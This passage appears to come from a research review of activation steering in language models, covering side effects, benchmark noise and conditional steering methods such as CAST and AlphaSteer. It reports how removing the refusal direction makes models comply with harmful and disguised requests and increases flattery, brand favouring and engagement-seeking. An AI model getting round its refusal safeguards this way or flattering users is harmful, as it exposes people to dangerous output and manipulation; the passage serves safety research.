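| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
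| Steering direction and probe, no map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual activation change and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The rule got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% of the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and the difference from the rule is too small to distinguish from chance. Most pairs with effects in both directions have the same sign each way, so a symmetric measure such as the cosine can do well on them. The rule's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and works for behaviours that have no usable steering direction.

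Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the activation change that steering actually caused barely improved the forecasts, while refitting the probes to data from steered models raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. Activations a few layers after the steered layer therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

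### What the map says about later layers

The forecasting results bear more directly on shared later computation than on the other three senses of entanglement. The map improved the correlation in all three models, which it should not have done if later layers passed each direction along unchanged.

However, the map can help without modelling what the layers compute. The researchers fitted it to ordinary text with a strong penalty on large weights, so it also suppresses directions along which activations vary little. To test how much this filtering contributes, they kept only the main directions of variation and carried them forward unchanged. The resulting correlation was 0.38 in Gemma-3-12B, close to the full map's 0.39, but only 0.21 in Qwen, where the full map reached 0.35. The evidence that the map captures later processing is therefore much stronger in Qwen.

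Even there, the map could reflect correlations in the training text. If thorough answers usually contain caveats, the map may learn to link the thoroughness direction to caveats even if no layer computes one from the other. A direct test would add the steering vector while the model processes a fixed text and measure how each later layer's activations change. Keeping the text fixed would also separate changes inside the model from the effects of the text it then writes.

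### The same side effects from a prompt

Prompting a model to adopt a style can also cause side effects, without activation steering. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly, expert or curious. A judge compared each answer with a neutral answer of about the same length and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. If a prompt had no effect on that quality, the judge should choose the styled answer half the time.

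Across all pairs of different styles, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made answers less professional in six of the eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, friendly answers won only 37.6% of comparisons for professionalism.

The effects were also asymmetric. In everyday conversation, asking a model to be helpful made it more outgoing, but asking it to be outgoing made it less helpful. In task-based conversations, asking for expertise made answers seem more curious, while asking for curiosity made them seem less expert. Such asymmetries can therefore arise from prompting alone, without activation steering.

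Cho and colleagues suggest that a style combines particular words and content. Friendly answers from one model contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", and more offers of help and good wishes, all of which can seem unprofessional. An expert answer may seem curious because it explores alternatives, and a curious answer may ask questions instead of responding with authority. These effects could occur even if friendliness and professionalism don't share a representation, because the conflict may lie in the sentences themselves. But the prompt also changes the model's activations, so shared representations remain possible.

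Restoring the suppressed style usually weakened the requested one. When Cho and colleagues asked for both styles in the prompt, the suppressed style's win rate rose by an average of 28.5 points, while the requested style's fell by 13.5. Adding a steering vector for the suppressed style raised its win rate by only 19.2 points and lowered the requested style's by 21.9. The averages cover slightly different sets of models, but they suggest that the styles conflict to some extent however a developer combines them, and that steering weakens the requested style more than prompting does.

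### Removing refusal, hallucination and bias

Changes in tone are often harmless, but steering can also alter how a model handles moral questions or vulnerable users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested for such changes with 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour and ability. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, hallucinate less and show less social bias.

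The researchers used five methods. Two remove a difference-of-means direction by setting the activations' component along it either to zero or to its average on the contrasting examples. The other three add a vector to the activations. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions, as Arditi and colleagues had done.

They call their measure of side effects entanglement:

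entanglement = √(average of squared changes in the non-target scores)

The root-mean-square change in scores cannot by itself show whether behaviours and abilities share representations. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also gives large changes more weight. If four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the result is 10, although the average change is 5. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged across models and methods.

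| Area affected | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Truthfulness and faithful rewording | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In almost every case, removing refusal worsened the social behaviours: flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and encouraging the user to stay in the conversation. Some of this may be because avoiding these behaviours can itself be a form of refusal. A model that tells a lonely user it can't be a real friend is declining an invitation, much as it declines a harmful request, so removing a general tendency to decline would affect both.

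The averages understate the side effects of successful refusal removal because they include three methods that add a vector and hardly reduced refusal. On validation prompts, these methods made the models comply with less than 7% of harmful requests, compared with 54% to 80% for the two removal methods. If the successful runs caused all the side effects, their figures would be roughly 1.7 times those in the table, or more than 20 points for social behaviours and about 1.5 points for reasoning.

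Removing refusal changed truthfulness and faithful rewording mostly for the better. The evaluation combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model quietly alters an opinion that a user asks it to rephrase. The improvement probably comes from the rephrasing test, since Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal lowers TruthfulQA scores. A model that no longer objects to an opinion may be less likely to soften it.

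### Different models, different side effects

The same intervention can have very different side effects in different models. Removing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral judgements, but had negligible effects on either in Qwen. Steering models not to contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, political shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward.

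In the main experiments, Llama chose neither of the offered political opinions 67% of the time, and Gemma chose neither 35% of the time. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the models gave to the two answer letters. A large shift in those probabilities doesn't mean that the model would express a different opinion to a user. If steering made Llama favour one letter whatever the options said, its score would move towards an even split, which would look like a shift to the right if Llama started on the left. This couldn't explain Gemma's shift if Gemma also started on the left.

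Side effects also varied between methods. Steering Llama to invent fewer facts reduced contradictions of the supplied text with one method but increased them with another. If a fixed link between these two kinds of hallucination caused the side effect, both methods should have changed contradictions in the same direction. The difference suggests that side effects depend on what each vector encodes and how the method applies it.

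Improving one safety-related behaviour can worsen another. Steering Llama towards better moral judgements raised its score by up to 21 points. With two of the methods, the model also contradicted supplied texts less often but became more biased and invented more facts. Steering to reduce bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but it changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen.

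Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition may be the cause. Shared computation later in the model or differences in how the vectors were built could also explain the results, and their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the damage is avoidable. Dropping the check on next-token probabilities often more than doubled the side effects of steering against refusal or hallucination. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target examples reduced the side effects of removing refusal to nearly what they were with the check, without losing effectiveness. This worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions, so the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

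### Random directions and refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering along random directions can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 1–13%, and that steering with unrelated sparse autoencoder features can have a similar effect. This seems to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that random directions barely change judged behaviour.

The way each study measured change may explain the difference. A fitted slope misses any change that is the same in both directions, so the cross-effect matrix would show no side effect if a random push weakened refusal equally in both. A count of harmful answers would record that change, and because the count would start from zero, it could only go up.

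Steering strength may also matter, as may the choice of behaviours in Ong and colleagues' small control. Their result therefore supports the claim that consistent changes in tone depend on the vector's direction, but it doesn't show that random steering is safe. If steering with an unrelated vector reduces refusal, that is only weak evidence that the vector's concept shares a representation with refusal, unless random vectors of the same size reduce refusal less.

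### From styles to abilities

The *SteeringSafety* results suggest that a behaviour can be closely tied to other behaviours but not to reasoning. Removing refusal changed moral judgements by 9.7 points but reasoning by 0.9. Both tests used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single token, so their format can't explain the gap. Moral judgements may depend on a representation of harm that removing refusal disturbs and that isn't needed to answer science questions.

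The two reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, were still fairly insensitive, because many ARC-Challenge questions are easy and small models do little better than guessing on GPQA. On a separate test of reasoning over long documents, steering changed scores by at most 6.1 points, but unsteered Llama scored only 26%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. None of the tests let the model write out its working, and earlier experiments found the largest losses when models did so.

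Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods changed with the side effect they measured, so a method that does little harm by one measure can do more by another. This also suggests that a garbled or less relevant answer is an unreliable guide to whether a method has damaged knowledge or mathematics.

Styles can still affect abilities through the text itself, for example when a terse model skips steps in a calculation. A researcher could test this with the cross-effect matrix by steering Gemma-3-4B towards each of the 52 behaviours, measuring GSM8K accuracy each time, and checking whether accuracy falls more when a vector makes the model terser. Any loss from refusal steering beyond that trend would be better evidence of a link between refusal and arithmetic.

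The forecasting rule could also be extended to abilities, because it needs a steering direction only for the behaviour that the researcher changes. A probe trained to predict whether the model will solve a problem correctly would forecast how refusal steering affects arithmetic. The researcher could then compare that forecast with the measured drop in accuracy at steering strengths too weak to garble the text.

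## What intact benchmark scores show

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards refusal and its arithmetic score stays at 70%. The researcher can conclude that refusal and arithmetic use separate representations only if they know that the test could have detected a loss and that the steering acted on the arithmetic problems at a strength that changes refusal. Several methods protect benchmark scores by barely steering the model on benchmark questions.

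### How small a loss a test can detect

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for answers that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. About two standard errors on either side of the score give a 95% range.

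| Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 171 | 66% | 3.6 points | 59% to 73% |
| 1,400 | 60% | 1.3 points | 57% to 63% |

Actual studies use samples of similar sizes. Nguyen and colleagues used 100 problems per benchmark, Sprejer and colleagues used 171 exam questions, and Lu and colleagues used 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro.

The difference between two scores includes the noise of both. If a model scored 70% without steering and 65% with it, each on a different sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points.

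Giving the model the same questions before and after steering removes much of this noise, because neither version can get an easier sample. The uncertainty then depends on how many answers change. Suppose that steering turns 8 right answers out of 100 questions into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. The score again falls from 70% to 65%, but the standard error of the change is

√(8 + 3 − 5²/100) ÷ 100 = 3.3 points

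That is half as large, but the true effect could still be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 1. If about one answer in ten changes, a researcher needs roughly 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. Without pairing, they would need about 8,000.

Miller's general formula implies that pairing halves the variance of the difference between two sets of scores when their correlation is 0.5, although the paper's worked example gives a reduction of only a third. The correlation between a steered model's scores and the unsteered model's should usually be higher than 0.5. In the example above, pairing cuts the variance by three-quarters.

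Even published standard errors can be too small. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, a two-point gap between scores is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

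A test can therefore show "no significant loss" simply because it was small. To claim that an ability survived, a researcher should decide in advance what loss would be negligible, say two points, and then check that the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses fixed bounds of this kind. The 100-question example would fail this check, even though its five-point loss isn't statistically significant.

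### Abilities hold while safety weakens

General benchmarks also miss changes close to the target behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- *General specificity* means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity* means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- *Robustness specificity* means that it keeps those related behaviours when conditions change, for example when a user disguises a harmful request.

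They first steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models should still refuse harmful requests, so the examples used to compute the vectors included such refusals. The table gives each model's unsteered score in per cent, with the change in points under difference-of-means steering in brackets.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on disguised requests |
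|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 (+8) | 55 (−7) | 45 (+5) | 97 (−4) | 55 (−28) |
| Qwen 7B | 84 (+10) | 62 (−3) | 19 (−1) | 88 (−2) | 60 (−16) |
| Llama 3B | 68 (+32) | 49 (+1) | 31 (+1) | 95 (−8) | 92 (−15) |
| Gemma 2B | 63 (+18) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16) |

Exam scores mostly held steady, while safety on disguised requests fell in every model. The other four steering methods gave similar results, except for one that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points.

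Some of the intact scores are weak evidence. Goyal and Daumé don't count the seven-point fall in Llama 8B as significant, but with 500 questions it is about 2.2 standard errors, even if the steered and unsteered scores are treated as independent samples. Gemma's arithmetic score could not fall, since it was already zero because the model did not follow the required answer format. Under more lenient marking, the steered and unsteered scores still differed little. The steering was also light, since it edited one token position in one layer.

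Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised harmful requests lie close to those for harmless ones, and they suggest that this is why steering makes the model comply with both. A simple threshold could produce this effect. Suppose the model refuses whenever its reading for harm is above 5, and the reading is 10 for a plain harmful request and 6 for a disguised one. If steering lowers both readings by 2, the model still refuses the plain request, at 8, but answers the disguised one, at 4. Steering changes both readings by the same amount but changes the model's behaviour only on the disguised request.

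Exam questions have thresholds too, so a model can still answer correctly after steering lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. An easy test can therefore miss a real disturbance that measuring this probability would reveal. Miller also recommends this measure, but to remove the noise from sampling one answer at a time.

The second experiment separates an ability from the way a model uses it. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. With no text, the steered models recalled facts about as well as before. With a text on the right topic but irrelevant to the question, difference-of-means steering lowered Qwen's accuracy from 25% to 4%. The model could still recall the facts, so steering seems to have lowered its accuracy by making it rely on the irrelevant text.

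### Small average changes, large exceptions

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models towards and away from nine behaviours, including sycophancy and openness but not refusal. Depending on the behaviour and the model, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. For three of the behaviours, they also tested the steered models on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They describe the scores as virtually unchanged, with the largest changes typically below 5%.

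| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Largest change | Unsteered TriviaQA | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0.0 | 33.7% | 1.1 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 8.5 | 47.0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 12.3 | 18.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 3.2 | 62.8% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 1.5 | 64.2% | 0.0 |

Llama 7B is a clear exception. Its MMLU and TriviaQA scores both fell under all six combinations of behaviour and sign, with MMLU falling by 6 points on average. This pattern is consistent with general damage as well as with overlapping representations.

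Several of the unchanged scores probably reflect problems with the tests. Gemma's MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no measurable knowledge to lose. Qwen 7B scored 20 points less than the smaller Qwen 3B, which suggests that the scoring missed many of its answers. Qwen 7B's largest change was a gain, which may mean only that steering made its answers easier to score. The TriviaQA scores of the four Qwen models changed by less than a tenth of a point in each of 24 steered settings. Steering strong enough to alter safety behaviour would probably have changed the number of correct answers at least once, so it may not have been active in that test.

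Steering Qwen 14B changed the success rate of one simple attack by 21 points on average, while its MMLU score changed by at most 3.2 points. The steered behaviours in this model therefore seem much more closely tied to refusal than to the knowledge MMLU tests.

Li and colleagues attribute the safety changes to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and that direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in attack success for the same attack. This correlation is much stronger than the one Ong and colleagues found, perhaps because Li and colleagues used only nine vectors per model, all built from the same kind of multiple-choice question. But removing the overlapping component reduced the safety changes by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect must come from elsewhere, such as other refusal directions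 or later layers that turn the rest of the vector into a refusal signal.

### Steering only some inputs

Conditional methods are meant to avoid side effects by steering only when an input seems to need it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which compares a prompt's activations with a "condition vector" and adds the refusal vector only if the match passes a threshold.

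*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested CAST alongside a version that adds the same refusal vector at the same strength to every prompt. The table gives the change in MMLU score in percentage points.

| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Conditional | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.5% | −3.4 | −20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | −1.2 | −21.6 |
| Llama 8B | 68.3% | −0.1 | −6.2 |
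| Gemma 4B | 58.4% | −0.5 | −17.2 |

Canesse and colleagues found that the refusal vector lowers exam scores when steering is always on, and so is applied to the exam questions. If they had tested only conditional steering, refusal and exam knowledge would have looked almost perfectly separate in Llama and Gemma. They didn't compare the vector with others of the same size, so the lower scores can't be attributed to refusal itself.

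The conditional method did have side effects on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Canesse and colleagues wrote such prompts by copying the structure of a harmful request or reusing its key words. The share answered fell by 26 percentage points for Llama and 22 for Gemma, while their MMLU scores barely changed.

The same method can also make refusal and ability look completely entangled. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that CAST lowered GSM8K scores to zero in all three of their models. They think it misclassified the maths problems as harmful prompts. Benchmark scores under conditional steering therefore depend heavily on where the threshold is set, and *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that the method is very sensitive to such settings.

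A benchmark cannot detect a capability loss from steering if none of its questions trigger steering. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) used a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, to decide which prompts to steer. Llama Guard 2 classified every MT-Bench question as safe, so the model answered the whole benchmark without steering.

Other methods vary the strength from token to token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic language, from neutral text. Its output, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the push. For ordinary addition, the edit becomes

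h′ = h + gαv

They report less toxicity and better-preserved performance than with CAST or AlphaSteer. But if g averages 0.05 on exam questions, a nominal push of 20 units moves those activations by 1 unit, so an intact score shows only that a push of 1 unit is harmless. Activation capping has the same limitation. Reporting the average push on the benchmark's tokens would make such scores much easier to interpret.

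Successful conditional steering provides evidence about correlated use. If a classifier can reliably trigger steering on harmful requests but not on arithmetic, the model's activations must differ between the two kinds of text. Both could still use overlapping directions or the same later computation.

### A push that vanishes on ordinary prompts

AlphaSteer has no threshold. Instead, Sheng and colleagues make the push depend on the activation itself:

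h′ = h + αMPh

The matrix P keeps only the part of the activation that lies in the null space of ordinary prompts, meaning the directions in which their activations are close to zero. The matrix M, which Sheng and colleagues fit to harmful prompts, maps that part to the refusal vector.

Suppose the stream has three numbers, and ordinary prompts always leave the third at zero. For an ordinary prompt at (7, 3, 0), P leaves (0, 0, 0), which stays zero when multiplied by any matrix, so the prompt gets no push. For a harmful prompt at (4, 2, 5), P leaves (0, 0, 5), which M might turn into a refusal vector of (2, −1, 1). That vector changes the first two numbers, which ordinary prompts also use. The null space therefore determines which prompts get a push but doesn't limit the push's direction.

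The table gives GSM8K scores without steering, with the refusal vector added to every prompt, and with AlphaSteer.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 0% | 79% |

AlphaSteer stopped between 92% and 98% of attacks on average, so it is a useful defence. But its arithmetic scores are no better evidence than CAST's exam scores that behaviours and abilities have separate representations, because the method is designed not to steer the model on ordinary prompts. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 problems, so a loss of several points could go undetected.

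When Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on four models, including the same Llama model, MMLU scores fell by between 2.5 points (in Llama) and 10.3 points. They had estimated the null space from chat instructions, and exam questions may use directions that those instructions don't. If so, some of the steering would have affected the model's activations on the exam questions. Estimating the null space from different ordinary prompts might remove the loss without changing how the model represents refusal or knowledge.

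### Training a model to tolerate steering

In 2024, Stickland and colleagues instead changed the model so that steering would disturb it less. They added steering vectors for many concepts, at random strengths, while Llama-2-7B-chat processed ordinary questions. They then trained its weights to make the steered model's next-token probabilities match those of the original, unsteered model. After training, they steered the model to resist attacks, with no classifier to turn the steering off.

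| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, trained | Attack success, original | Attack success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

The attack in the table supplies the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it. At the moderate strength, training reduced the drop in MT-Bench score from 0.48 points to 0.20. At the higher strength, it reduced the drop from 1.86 to 1.46, with the same protection against the attack.

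The improvement shows that part of the loss was avoidable, since a trained model can be steered and still answer well. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because training may have separated computations that used to interact. Training could also have taught the model to ignore the vector on ordinary questions. Stickland and colleagues think that steering still works on attacks because attacks differ from the training questions. If so, the trained weights function much like CAST's threshold, and the vector may no longer change the target behaviour on ability benchmarks.

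Their sycophancy test avoids part of this problem by measuring behaviour and accuracy on the same questions. For each TruthfulQA question, the user favoured a randomly chosen answer. When they steered the trained model away from sycophancy, it chose the user's answer less often and the correct answer more often than the original model at the same steering strength. However, ignoring random suggestions should by itself raise accuracy, so the gain could hide a small loss of knowledge.

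### Leaving the push on

Steering that stays on during the benchmark is a much better test of whether the behaviour and the ability are separate. If the vector changes the target behaviour on prompts similar to the benchmark's, and a large test rules out any important loss of ability, then that vector, at that strength, neither overlaps harmfully with the ability nor disrupts it in later layers.

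The always-on results from Sheng and colleagues partly provide such a test. The refusal vector made Llama refuse 96% of the harmless XSTest questions, but it still solved 65% of the arithmetic problems, down from 81%. Steered Qwen answered 72% of the XSTest questions but solved only 1% of the arithmetic problems. The loss of arithmetic therefore doesn't follow from how much a model refuses. Qwen's answers to everyday instructions beat those of the unsteered model only 4.5% of the time, so steering had probably damaged its text in general.

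Intact benchmark scores under constant steering can't rule out that an ability depends on the steered variable. Adding the same vector to every token's activations doesn't change the differences between tokens, so an ability that relies on those differences could survive even if it needs the variable.

Removing the variable is a better test of dependence, provided the researcher includes a task that the removal should impair. If the model could no longer tell dangerous messages from safe ones, but its arithmetic score stayed within two points of normal, an ineffective edit could not explain the intact arithmetic.
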